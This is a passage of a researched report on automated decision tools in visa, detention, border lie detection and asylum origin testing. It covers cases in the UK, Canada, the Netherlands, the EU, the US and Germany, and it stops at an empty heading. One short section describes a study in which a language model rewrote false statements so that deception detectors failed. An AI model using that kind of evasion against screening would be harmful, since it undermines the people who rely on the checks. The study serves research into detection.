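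No court ruled on these arguments. In a letter of 3 August 2020, the government's lawyers agreed that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and promised that officials would not consider nationality in the meantime. The government denied that the tool was discriminatory and did not accept the charity's allegations (Euronews, *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020).

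### What replaced the streaming tool

The replacement system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), used nationality again. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* found 41 active risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to more senior officers as "complex". Each profile combined nationality with other characteristics, and the Home Office had written an equality assessment for every one.

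Ministers still approve a list of nationalities for closer examination. A nationality can be listed because of how many of its members claim asylum in the UK, or because of its refusal rate under certain immigration rules on false documents and deception. Counting only those refusals is much narrower than counting all refusals, but it does not remove the feedback loop. If two nationalities submit forged bank statements equally often and officers check only one of them, only that nationality will build up a record of deception.

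One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied at a certain visa centre for a six-month visit. The Home Office justified it on the grounds that about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The other 94% or so faced longer waits too. Inspectors also couldn't see how the profile would help, because it did not specify what officers should check.

CARS appears to have reduced the influence of sorting on decisions. One manager told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", much as the critics had alleged and the department had denied. In 81% of the cases they sampled, inspectors were completely satisfied that the routing had not influenced the decision. The tool also directed checks usefully. In one week the Croydon office identified 80 to 100 forgeries among the applications it had sent for extra verification.

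An audit of the software alone would have missed most of the problems in the work around it. Staff typed some details into CARS by hand, under daily targets of 50 to 70 applications, and decision-makers complained that routing errors were increasing. One office kept a notebook of informal risk profiles outside the system, some of which used protected characteristics with no equality assessment. Some of the formal assessments took their statistics from Wikipedia.

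### Canada's approve-only models

Canada uses models trained on past decisions. Its immigration department began in 2018 with online visitor visa applications from China and India, and in January 2022 extended the system to all visitor visa applications from abroad. Experienced officers also write rules and review those the models produce.

The software sorts applications into tiers. It can approve eligibility for the most routine ones, which means accepting that the applicant is a genuine visitor. An officer then checks for security or criminal problems before issuing the visa. For all other applications, an officer assesses eligibility as usual. The software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusing one. Unlike this software, Chinook, Canada's tool for displaying and processing files in bulk, does not sort applications by a learned score.

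The department defends the models as a way to speed up easy cases and free officers for difficult ones. The ban on automated refusals is a real safeguard, because a person has looked at every refused applicant's file. But it does not make the outcomes equal. In an invented example, two countries each send 1,000 equally good applications. The model approves 700 from the first and 200 from the second, and officers review the rest and refuse 30% of them. The first country gets 90 refusals and the second gets 240.

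The automatic approvals can also contaminate later training data. If the department trains its next model on them, that model will partly learn from the previous model's decisions. The department's published safeguards include having officers review a random sample of files by hand, which supplies decisions the model did not make. This sample tests the model properly only if the officers don't know how the model rated each file.

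### Dutch visa profiles

The Dutch foreign ministry has used profiles to sort short-stay visa applications since 2015, according to *Ethnic Profiling*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the newspaper NRC. The ministry's system, Information Supported Decision-Making (IOB), places each application in a fast, regular or intensive track. Its risk profiles include Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who apply in Paramaribo, and unmarried Nepalese men aged about 35 to 40 who want tourist visas.

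The ministry commissioned a bias test from the technology company SigmaRed, whose *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) sets out the thresholds. According to the report, the system uses fixed rules and does not learn by itself. Analysts form groups from at least 200 past applications and look at each group's refusal rate and hit rate. The hit rate reflects matches with information from partner agencies such as the border police and the repatriation service. A group with a hit rate above 5% becomes a risk profile whatever its refusal rate. A group with a hit rate between 1% and 5% becomes one only if officers also refused more than 16% of the group.

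Refusals can therefore change the risk label only for groups in the middle band. A group with a hit rate of 2% and a refusal rate of 15% avoids the label, but if a few more refusals raise its refusal rate to 17%, its members may go to the intensive track. Lighthouse Reports found that officers refused 33% of applications in that track in March 2023, compared with 3.5% in the normal one. SigmaRed warned that a feedback loop could arise if officers took the track into account when deciding.

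It is still unknown whether risk profiles influence decisions on applications. SigmaRed compared decisions on applicants with similar characteristics and estimated that an "opportunity" profile, the opposite of a risk profile, was associated with an 87-point increase in the chance of approval. That figure is not a credible measure of the system's influence, because the raw gap between the tracks was only about 30 points and adjusting for differences between applicants should not normally triple it. The method also requires similar applicants with different profiles, and there are few of these because the ministry uses the same characteristics to assign profiles. SigmaRed declined to conclude that the profiles caused the decisions and recommended an experiment.

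The company's fairness test counted the system as fair to a group if the share of the group in risk profiles was in line with its refusal rate. Only Yemenis, who made 0.121% of applications, fell outside the accepted range. But a system that copied officers' refusals would pass this test even if officers were already refusing some nationality unfairly. The report also treats false positives as irrelevant because the system only groups applications. But a false positive can delay a traveller who would have gone home on time, since the median wait is 13 days in the intensive track and 6 in the fast one.

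Officials have long been divided over the system. The ministry's own data protection officer advised it to "immediately stop" profiling applicants partly by nationality and treating them differently as a result. *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (DutchNews, 2023) reports that the Dutch privacy regulator summoned the minister that year to explain the system in person. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that officers always assess applications against the conditions in the EU Visa Code. Officials also said three outside experts had found the use of nationality proportionate.

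The government's strongest legal support is a February 2023 ruling by the appeal court in The Hague, which the government cited in another Tweede Kamer document. The court held that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if the distinction is relevant to reaching the right visa decision. That leaves open whether refusal rates are good enough evidence of relevance.

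The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in *Information Supported Decision*, a Dutch Algorithm Register entry last changed in March 2025, that the system makes the handling of applications more objective and that its advice is never a ground for refusal. The ministry also compares officers' decisions with the advice to see whether they are following it blindly, a tendency known as automation bias. This check is sensible, but a high rate of agreement could mean either that officers are deferring to the system or that its advice is good. The system was still in use in February 2026, when the ministry updated its entry in the register's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs* listing.

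### ETIAS, the EU travel permit

People who don't need a visa for the EU face less scrutiny before they travel, and the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, ETIAS, will change that. Travellers will have to apply online for a permit before a short visit. The system will then run three kinds of check:

1. It compares the application with EU and international databases, which hold such things as stolen passports, entry bans and past overstays.
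2. It searches a watchlist of people whom police or security authorities connect with terrorism or other serious crime.
3. It applies screening rules, an algorithm that compares the traveller's details with risk indicators for security, irregular migration and epidemic disease.

If ETIAS finds no match, it issues the permit automatically. If it finds one, staff in a central unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, check that the match is genuine. Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) explains that officials in a member state must then review the match manually and approve or refuse the application. As in Canada, the system can approve applications automatically but cannot refuse them. The EU said its border systems would make life easier for frequent travellers and improve monitoring of the external border.

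The screening rules are the most disputed part of ETIAS. The regulation lets officials build risk indicators by combining age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation. It also forbids indicators based solely on sex or age, or on information revealing race, ethnic origin, religion and several other characteristics. These two provisions conflict in practice because a person's place of residence often reveals their ethnic origin or religion.

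Frontex's *ETIAS/EES* page says the five members of the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board come from Frontex's fundamental rights office, its consultative forum, the two EU data protection bodies and the EU's rights agency. According to Statewatch, the board's guidance includes nationality and country or city of residence among its examples of prohibited risk indicators, because they can act as proxies for colour, race or ethnic origin. It gives the example of Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American, so an indicator for Detroit residents would mostly flag Black travellers even though the form has no question about race. The board is advisory, so Frontex and the member states can decide how closely to follow its recommendations.

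ETIAS could also develop its own feedback loop, because the regulation lets officials define risks using abnormal rates of refused travel permits, as well as abnormal rates of overstaying in a group of travellers.

A 2022 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice limits how far the EU can automate this kind of profiling. Case C-817/19 concerned a law that requires airlines to hand over passenger data, which police units compare with risk criteria. The law requires these criteria to be set in advance, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that such systems could deprive people of an effective remedy because they are opaque, and a passenger cannot challenge a result that nobody can explain.

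The ruling concerned airline data, so it does not directly settle what ETIAS may do, but its reasoning about remedies applies well because travellers will be able to appeal against a refused permit. The harder case is a model that finds patterns in overstay data and proposes an indicator for officials to approve, since they might not know why the model chose it. eu-LISA, the agency that builds ETIAS, has said that the system may use AI. EU information systems already running by August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply with the AI Act.

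In another Belgian case pending before the court, the Ligue des droits humains, which also brought C-817/19, is challenging the Belgian law that puts ETIAS into effect. Belgium defines a security risk broadly enough to include threats to public order or to one member state's international relations. The court has to decide whether this definition violates purpose limitation, the rule that authorities may process personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes.

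The EU planned to launch ETIAS, its travel permit system, at the end of 2026, but in August it postponed the launch indefinitely (Euronews, *Europe has officially delayed the roll out of the ETIAS travel permit*, 2026). Frontex had already warned of a growing risk that the data protection assessment would not be ready, and complained that the European Commission had still not issued legal guidance due in 2024.

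### Which island states ETIAS would cover

Citizens of several low-lying or storm-prone island states can visit the EU for up to 90 days in any 180 without a visa. These states include Tuvalu, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Tonga, Samoa and Solomon Islands, and Dominica and Grenada in the Caribbean. ETIAS would cover all of them. Citizens of the Maldives, Fiji, Haiti and Vanuatu need visas. Vanuatu lost its exemption because it sold passports to investors.

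Small populations make group statistics unreliable. If 40 Tuvaluans visited Europe in a year and two stayed too long, their overstay rate would be 5%, and a single family's decision could double it. The Dutch ministry's minimum of 200 applications guards against this to some extent. For people from these islands, a permit would give no right to settle, but without one an airline would normally refuse to let them board. Anyone refused boarding would then have no chance to ask for asylum in Europe.

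### Screening people who already hold visas

The United States now continues to screen people after they have received visas. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to help review foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas or other groups that the US lists as terrorist organisations. In August the department said it was continuously checking everyone with a valid US visa, more than 55 million people. It revoked more than 100,000 visas between President Trump's return to office and January 2026.

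Officials defend continuous checks because a visa holder may commit a crime or overstay years after the visa is approved, which a single check at the start would miss. This argument is strong for criminal records, which identify a person and an event, but much weaker for social media posts, where software has to judge what someone meant.

Continuous screening also lets the government apply a new rule immediately to everyone who has already passed the old one. Even a check that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the 55 million visa holders would produce 55,000 false positives.

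### The US detention score

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for deportation, introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 and 2013. An officer entered facts about the person's criminal record, family, address and any earlier failure to appear. The software used points to rate the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It then recommended detention, release on bond or release under supervision, or left the choice to a supervisor. Officers could depart from the recommendation.

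The score was supposed to make detention more consistent and limit it to people who needed to be detained. But in 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, found the tool time-consuming and ineffective at determining whom to release and on what conditions.

In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its risk assessment software so that it could no longer recommend release, even for someone it rated as a low flight risk and a low risk to public safety. The people being detained could not have seen the change. It became public because lawyers and journalists obtained records and questioned the agency.

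According to figures obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it had rated low risk from 2013 to June 2017. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released about 3%. The software change probably contributed, but the figures are not enough to tell how much, because the Trump administration had also ordered officers to detain more people. ICE responded that officers still made the final decision. That was formally true, but an officer who wanted to release someone could no longer cite a recommendation to do so.

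The organisation and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence office, sued in 2020 in a case now known as *Velesaca v. Decker*. They argued that the New York office had in effect adopted a policy of releasing nobody, although the law required officers to consider each person individually. On 31 March 2020 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction and ordered the office to make individual assessments. Oversight that only tested the accuracy of the risk ratings would have missed the problem, because it arose from officials changing what the software could recommend.

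Since July 2025, the score has mattered less for the large group of people who entered the country without inspection. ICE adopted the position that they must stay in detention, without a bond hearing, while their cases continue, and the Board of Immigration Appeals endorsed it that September. Where this policy applies, a low risk rating cannot get anyone released. Many federal judges have rejected this reading of the law, and appeal courts have disagreed about it.

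### The UK's IPIC tool

The Home Office uses another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), for people already in the country. It searches immigration records and recommends which cases officials should act on, including possible removals. Privacy International, a British campaign group, obtained documents about it in 2024 after a long dispute over access. The documents show that IPIC can draw on biometric data, ethnicity, health information and criminal convictions, but not how it weighs them.

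Officials must write an explanation when they reject an IPIC recommendation, but not when they accept one. It is reasonable to record why staff override a tool, since the explanations can reveal its mistakes. But the extra work gives busy officials a reason to agree, and managers learn nothing about recommendations that were accepted too quickly. The Home Office could ask for a short reason in both cases, or require one for a random sample of acceptances.

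The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based tool that helps staff manage their workload, and says an official reviews every recommendation. It has withheld details, arguing that people could use them to evade immigration control. It made the same argument about the streaming tool, whose treatment of refusals became public only through litigation. In October 2026, Open Rights Group still described IPIC as opaque in *New report* (2026), and accused officials of routinely citing national security to refuse information requests about AI in the immigration system.

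## Lie detection trials at borders

iBorderCtrl, a research project that the EU funded with €4.5 million from 2016 to 2019, tried to detect whether travellers were lying. Visa offices, by contrast, score people from records such as their nationality, age or earlier refusals. The project was meant to speed up checks on non-EU citizens at land borders and catch more illegal crossings. Alongside document and fingerprint checks, it included an "automatic deception detection system" based on Silent Talker, software from Manchester Metropolitan University in England.

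### How the detector worked

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure from the traveller's side. Before the trip, the traveller uploaded her passport from home and answered questions from an avatar of a border guard while her webcam filmed her face. She then received a QR code. A guard at the border scanned it and saw a score out of 100, which helped the guard decide how closely to check her.

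The developers, O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how the software turned the video into a verdict:

1. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from labelled examples, find the head and each eye in every frame.
2. Other networks record what state each part is in, for example whether the left eye is closed or half closed.
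3. The software follows 38 of these features, or channels, and summarises them over one-second slots of 30 frames. It discards any slot in which it cannot find the face and both eyes.
4. A final network converts each slot into a score between -1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
5. The software averages the scores for each answer. An average of -0.05 or less means truthful, +0.05 or more means deceptive, and anything in between means unknown.

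Suppose a four-second answer gets slot scores of +0.6, -0.2, +0.3 and -0.3. The average is +0.1, so the software labels the answer deceptive, although two of the four scores indicated truthfulness. The unknown band covers only a twentieth of the scale, so an average slightly above or below zero is enough for the software to label an answer deceptive or truthful.

### The suitcase experiment

O'Shea and colleagues tested the detector on 32 volunteers, who each packed a suitcase with things like a T-shirt and toothpaste. Fifteen of them kept their own identities and could answer every question truthfully. The other 17 played liars. They learned a false identity with a name, a short life story and a relative, and a member of the research team helped them hide a forbidden item in a perfume box. The item was either seeds, soap powder that stood in for drugs, or a test tube that supposedly held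 an infectious disease. All 32 then answered the same 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?", from a still picture of the avatar. The recordings produced about 86,600 one-second slots.

In the first test, the developers put slots from the same volunteers in both the training and test sets. Their best network correctly labelled 96.55% of the truthful test slots and 96.78% of the deceptive ones. These figures are misleading because each volunteer supplied about 2,700 slots on average and played only one role, truthful or deceptive. If the network learned to recognise how one woman tilted her head, it could label the rest of her footage correctly without learning anything about lying. That would not help at a border, where the network would have to judge people it had not been trained on.

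The second test was closer to that. The developers picked one truthful and one deceptive volunteer at random, trained the network on the other 30 people, and tested it on those two. They did this nine times.

| Test pair | Accuracy on the truthful person (%) | Accuracy on the deceptive person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 57 |
| 2 | 50 | 36 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 72 | 100 |
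| 7 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 38 | 100 |
| 9 | 80 | 60 |
| Average | 75.55 | 73.66 |

The averages hide large differences between people. The network was right every time about five of the nine liars and almost always wrong about another. With so few people and such a wide spread, a rough 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on liars runs from about 47% to 100%, so its true accuracy on them could be no better than a coin toss.

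The averages may also overstate the detector's accuracy. The developers adjusted the thresholds by hand using data from the same experiment, and they do not explain how they counted "unknown" answers. Seven of the ten women in the study played liars, and according to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, gender was one of the network's 38 inputs. The network could therefore have improved its score by classifying women as deceptive more often. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also argue that thousands of slots from one face are too alike to count as separate examples, which leaves about 30 people from whom to learn a pattern in 38 features.

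O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called the work a first stage and wrote that they had not tuned the networks, had too little training data, and had an uneven mix of men, women and ethnic groups. They expected a larger sample to improve accuracy on people who were not in the training data. It might, but the volunteers were following a script and had nothing to lose, so a larger sample of such volunteers would not show how the detector performs on frightened travellers or practised smugglers.

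### What those rates would mean at a crossing

Even if the average rates held at a real border, most flags would be wrong, because most travellers are honest. If 10,000 people crossed and 1 in 100 lied, the detector would flag about 74 of the 100 liars (73.66%) and wrongly flag about 2,420 of the 9,900 honest travellers (24.45%). Only about 3% of its 2,494 flags would be right, and it would miss 26 liars.

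Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik did the same calculation with 5 liars in every 100 travellers and found that just under 14% of flagged travellers would actually be lying. About a quarter of all travellers would have to be lying for a flag to be correct half the time.

A defender of the system could reply that a flag only leads to a longer conversation with a guard. On these figures, questioning the flagged quarter of travellers would reach 74 of the 100 liars, while questioning a random quarter would reach about 25. That would be an improvement if the rates held and guards treated a flag as weak evidence. But 2,420 honest people would also face extra questioning, and some groups would be questioned more than others if the detector made more mistakes about them.

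Correctly flagging a lie can also do harm. A farmer whose harvests failed might falsely tell iBorderCtrl's avatar that he was coming on holiday, because he could see no other way in, and still be in danger at home. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that iBorderCtrl treated deception as a sign of guilt, which is a particularly poor assumption for people seeking protection.

### The dispute over the psychology

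The idea that a face can give away a lie owes much to the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In the 1960s Ekman showed photographs of Europeans to people in New Guinea who had little contact with the outside world, and found that they could often match the faces to emotions. He later studied film of known liars frame by frame and concluded that they could not control every facial muscle. On this theory, a hidden emotion shows up as a micro-expression lasting between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second.

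Other psychologists dispute nearly every step. *Borderline decisions* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) reviews the arguments. Micro-expressions may reveal that someone is suppressing an emotion, but honest people do that too, and people express emotions differently depending on culture and social setting. A 2003 analysis of 158 possible cues to deception, cited by Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, found most of them unreliable. One explanation is that honest people work as hard as liars to look honest when a lot depends on an interview. In a 2024 paper quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer conclude that no behavioural cue robustly separates liars from truth-tellers.

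O'Shea and colleagues reply that their network does not depend on Ekman being right. It analyzes microgestures, such as one eye going from open to half closed, which are smaller than micro-expressions and mean nothing individually. The network searches for combinations that accompany lying, so it doesn't matter whether psychologists have interpreted any single movement correctly. The developers also wrote that research on micro-expressions was not persuasive evidence for using the technique at borders.

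This reply is reasonable but limited. Doctors used some drugs successfully long before anyone knew how they worked, and Minkin and Brandner accept that a disputed theory would matter little if the system were accurate enough. But without a theory, the only evidence for the system is its test results, which came from 32 people. The system also relies on some theory, because its developers assume that stress, mental effort, self-control and the pleasure of fooling someone affect how liars behave. The first three are also common in honest people speaking to a uniformed official in a foreign language. More data will not reveal a consistent pattern of lying across people if there isn't one.

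The cameras were another weak point. Researchers who study micro-expressions typically film at 200 frames a second. iBorderCtrl used ordinary webcams at 30, so the shortest expressions would last about one frame.

### How well people detect lies

Minkin and Brandner cite an analysis of many earlier studies in which untrained people told lies from truth 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. If border guards were right 54% of the time about both groups in the example above, they would flag 54 liars and 4,554 honest travellers. The detector would flag more liars and fewer honest travellers.

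Training may help people detect lies. In another study that Minkin and Brandner cite, trained parole officers averaged 76.7% accuracy, slightly above the detector's average of 74.6%. Minkin and Brandner argue that a tool for supporting experts should be more accurate than the experts, and that this one was not. But the two figures come from different tests with different liars, so a two-point gap is weak evidence about which is better. Guards also have better methods than watching faces. They can check a hotel booking, call a relative or ask a follow-up question, and in the suitcase experiment they could have opened the perfume box.

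### AVATAR in the United States and Canada

An older American system, AVATAR, had already gone through trials at real border posts. Researchers at the University of Arizona built it with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. The kiosk has a talking face on a screen and sensors that can track a person's voice, eyes and movements. In Security Today (2011), one of its developers put its accuracy in laboratory studies at about 89%. He also described a test in Warsaw in which some EU border guards tried to get mock bombs past the kiosk. It flagged all of them, along with some innocent guards.

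The first trials with real applicants took place at Nogales, Arizona, between December 2011 and August 2012. Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues describe 258 interviews in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*. The interviewees were volunteers who had applied for a faster lane at the Mexican border. The interview kiosk analysed only their voices. It compared each answer with the same person's other answers, so that general nervousness would not count against anyone, and highlighted unusual answers in colour on an officer's tablet.

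The detector flagged 34% of answers in the first round and 39% in the second. In one interview it marked 16 of 21 answers as suspicious. The researchers did not test whether the flags were right, but most were probably false alarms, since applicants had already passed background checks and officers rejected few people at this stage. The flags did not differ significantly between US and Mexican citizens, or between interviews in English and Spanish. This is some evidence against bias by nationality or language, though a detector that flagged answers at random would produce the same result.

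The trial was more informative about how such a machine works in an office. The kiosk sometimes recorded "yes" as "no". Some officers did not know the tablet existed, and one thought "voice quality", a measure of possible deception, meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. Officers were free to ignore the flags, and the kiosk played no part in deciding who was accepted.

In Canada, 82 volunteers went through a mock customs interview at an Ottawa airport, half of them carrying a package of pretend drugs. San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) reports that eye-tracking worked best, because the smugglers tended to avoid looking at a picture of drugs on the screen. It gives no accuracy figure. The method depends on knowing what the person might be hiding, and no picture would obviously expose a plan to overstay a visa.

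Aaron Elkins, one of AVATAR's developers, told the university that there is "no Pinocchio's nose" and that a detector must combine several measurements, but he considered the kiosk "fully ready for implementation". Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* reports that the researchers claimed a success rate of 60 to 75%, well below the earlier laboratory figure, and that US officials found the kiosk too slow for regular use.

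### The field pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia

iBorderCtrl also reached real borders, but very little is known about what happened there. In early 2019 the project announced six months of trials at four land crossings in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Its final report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, published by the EU's research information service, describes two phases of tests with "very interesting and promising results". It contains no error rates.

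The European Commission later played down the trials. In *Parliamentary question* (2020), an official reply to a member of the European Parliament, it passed on the project's statement that only project staff had taken part in the tests, and added that the project had never planned to pilot a working system.

That is hard to reconcile with the experience of a reporter from The Intercept, who tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four answers as false and scored her 48 out of 100. A Hungarian police officer told her that the result called for further checks, but nobody carried them out. She saw her score only after making a formal request under EU data protection law. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that someone outside the project took the test at a real crossing.

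In 2018 the project had nine test pairs and planned to collect more data, so it should have been able to publish much better figures by the end of the pilots. But according to *iBorderCtrl*, a page by Patrick Breyer, the German politician who took the EU to court over the project, the Commission admitted that the project had not evaluated how many people the detector flagged, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups.

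### TRESSPASS, the follow-on project

The EU continued to fund similar research. TRESSPASS, which drew on iBorderCtrl's results, received about €8 million to study risk-based checks on travellers. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reports that the TRESSPASS website answered "Yes, in the general sense" when asked whether the project was examining lie detectors. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and campaign group, found a project document describing an interview tool that looked for smiling, blinking, leaning and hand movements. The document called the link between these movements and "insincerity or nervousness" a hypothesis, but the tool would have raised the risk level of people who were nervous and not lying.

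As of 2024, no EU border used lie or emotion detectors in regular operation, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024). The EU's AI Act does not ban their use at borders.

### The Breyer case

Breyer, who later sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked for iBorderCtrl's documents in November 2018. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, withheld most of them to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. He sued in March 2019.

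While the case was under way, Breyer restored the blacked-out parts of one document, the project's communication plan. The project partners had written that using their results might require legal reforms, including for deception detection, and proposed approaching politicians, the Commission and border authorities. They also worried that a controversial public debate could get in the way. The plan undercuts the Commission's assurance that this was only research, although researchers often promote their findings and it is not improper for them to point out that a technology would need a new law.

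In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour. It found that the agency had not properly examined his request and had withheld too much. It also recognised a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology. But it let the agency withhold information about iBorderCtrl's own tools, including their reliability and the risk of discrimination. The agency then released many documents with heavy redactions.

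Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest outweighed commercial interests because taxpayers had paid for the whole project and the technology threatened fundamental rights. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. The law firm DeBandt's *Breyer Case* explains that the judges accepted that public funding can create a real interest in disclosure, but held that this argument was too general to override commercial secrecy.

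The Court of Justice corrected the General Court on one important point. The General Court had reasoned that the project's partners were already obliged to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that this obligation does not prove the partners have met it, so it cannot justify refusing documents that would let people check. The correction did not change the outcome, because the judges treated the General Court's mistake as a side argument.

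*EU*, a reaction from the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19, criticises the ruling but welcomes some of its principles: that only the tools and technologies a project develops can count as trade secrets, that its results are not automatically secret, and that the public can request documents while research is under way. These principles will help people who request documents in future only if projects measure the right things. No court could have ordered the release of iBorderCtrl's field error rates, because the project had not calculated them.

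### Language models as lie detectors

Newer research looks for signs of deception in words rather than faces. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used thousands of short written stories, some about events the writers remembered and others about events they had made up. In such studies, people do little better than chance when they simply judge whether a statement is deceptive, but they are right 65 to 70% of the time when they rely only on how detailed it is. A small language model trained on the stories was right about 80% of the time. However, another language model could rewrite false stories so that both people and software did no better than guessing.

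General-purpose models not trained to detect lies have done worse. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports on 12 experiments in which David Markowitz and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, to judge recordings of people. In one experiment, it identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truthful statements, because it labelled most speakers as liars. At those rates, it would flag 86 liars and about 7,970 honest people among the 10,000 travellers above.

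The model's bias also changed with the setting. It tended to classify people as lying in interviews about cheating, but as truthful when they talked about their friends. Current models are much more capable and may do better, but an asylum authority would struggle to find out, because it rarely learns which applicants lied. A model that did well on stories about holidays could still fail on an account of torture given through an interpreter.

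## Software that tests a person's origin: dialect, phones and documents

An asylum officer needs to know which country an applicant comes from to judge the danger there. In the EU, nationality can now also put an applicant into a faster procedure. Origin looks easier to check than an account of torture, whose truth is hard to judge from a person's face or words. An accent, a phone or a birth certificate can contain signs of where someone comes from.

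Many asylum applicants have no passport to prove their origin. In Germany, 65% of people who first applied for asylum in 2025 presented no passport, passport substitute or identity card, according to *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), the federal government's written answer to members of parliament. The share was 98% for Guineans, 91% for Somalis and 14% for Vietnamese. The total appears to include 17,707 babies born in Germany, so it would overstate how many people arrived without papers.

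Applicants without papers can still have strong claims. Excluding cases closed on formal grounds, 44.3% of them received protection in 2025, compared with 37.5% of all applicants. Their rate is probably higher because people from Somalia and Eritrea, who often qualify, seldom have papers.

### How Germany's dialect software works

Germany's asylum authority, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), has commissioned language analyses from linguists since 1998. In March 2017, DW's *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin* (2017) reported that BAMF planned to automate the work with technology that financial firms use to verify callers. Weeks later, the public learned that a German far-right extremist had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. BAMF introduced its dialect recognition software, DIAS, the same year.

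Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) and a staff tutorial, BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), describe the procedure:

1. Staff use DIAS on applicants over 14 who have no identity documents, or whose documents may be forged or improperly obtained. This usually happens when the person files the claim, before the asylum interview.
2. An officer enters the case number, and the system rings a telephone in the office. The applicant takes the receiver and describes a picture in her mother tongue for two to three minutes.
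3. The software checks whether the recording contains enough speech and not too much noise. If it fails, the officer should record again.
4. The software compares the applicant's pronunciation, the frequency of different sounds and her sentence structure with its language models, which are statistical summaries of how speakers of each dialect talk.
5. It sends a report to her file with a percentage for each likely dialect, for example 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

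These dialects sound different. For example, the word for coffee begins with a hard "g" in Baghdad, but most people in Damascus drop the first consonant. BAMF bought most of its training recordings from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania and added samples of its own.

DIAS covers five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf), as well as Farsi and Dari, the forms of Persian spoken in Iran and Afghanistan. BAMF added Pashto in 2022 and dropped it in April 2023. DIAS has no Somali model, so it could not help a Somali teacher without papers.

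### From dialect to nationality

DIAS estimates a person's dialect, a way of speaking that is typical of a place or group. But the officer needs to know the person's nationality, which is a legal tie to a state and often doesn't match the dialect.

People on both sides of a border may speak alike. An official quoted in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) gives the example of Daraa, a Syrian town near Jordan. Its dialect is also spoken across the border, so a speaker whose result is "Levantine" could equally be Syrian or Jordanian. At the time, Syrians generally received protection in Germany, while officials regarded Jordan as safe.

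The software could support a false claim in the case of Daraa, but it could also contradict a true one elsewhere in Syria. People in the far east of the country speak much like their neighbours in Iraq, so DIAS may label a Syrian from there as Iraqi. The label would fairly describe her speech, but it would make her claim to be Syrian look false.

Long stays abroad cause the same problem. Suppose the son of Afghan refugees grew up in Tehran. He speaks the Farsi of his school friends, but he is an Afghan citizen and Iran never gave him a passport. If DIAS reports 90% Farsi, the result is correct about his dialect but suggests the wrong nationality to the officer.

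Manzotti notes in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* that, according to the EU's own guidance, language analysis reveals where a person has socialised, not their nationality. Manzotti would prefer officers to ask about the applicant's birthplace, the parents' nationality and any attempts to obtain a passport. These questions would help the man from Tehran much more than a second recording would.

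The boundaries between dialects are also blurred. Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, told AlgorithmWatch that separating spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto clearly was "probably pretty much hopeless" (AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*). Liberman is not an expert on Persian languages, but his organisation supplied most of BAMF's training data.

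### What an 85% recognition rate means

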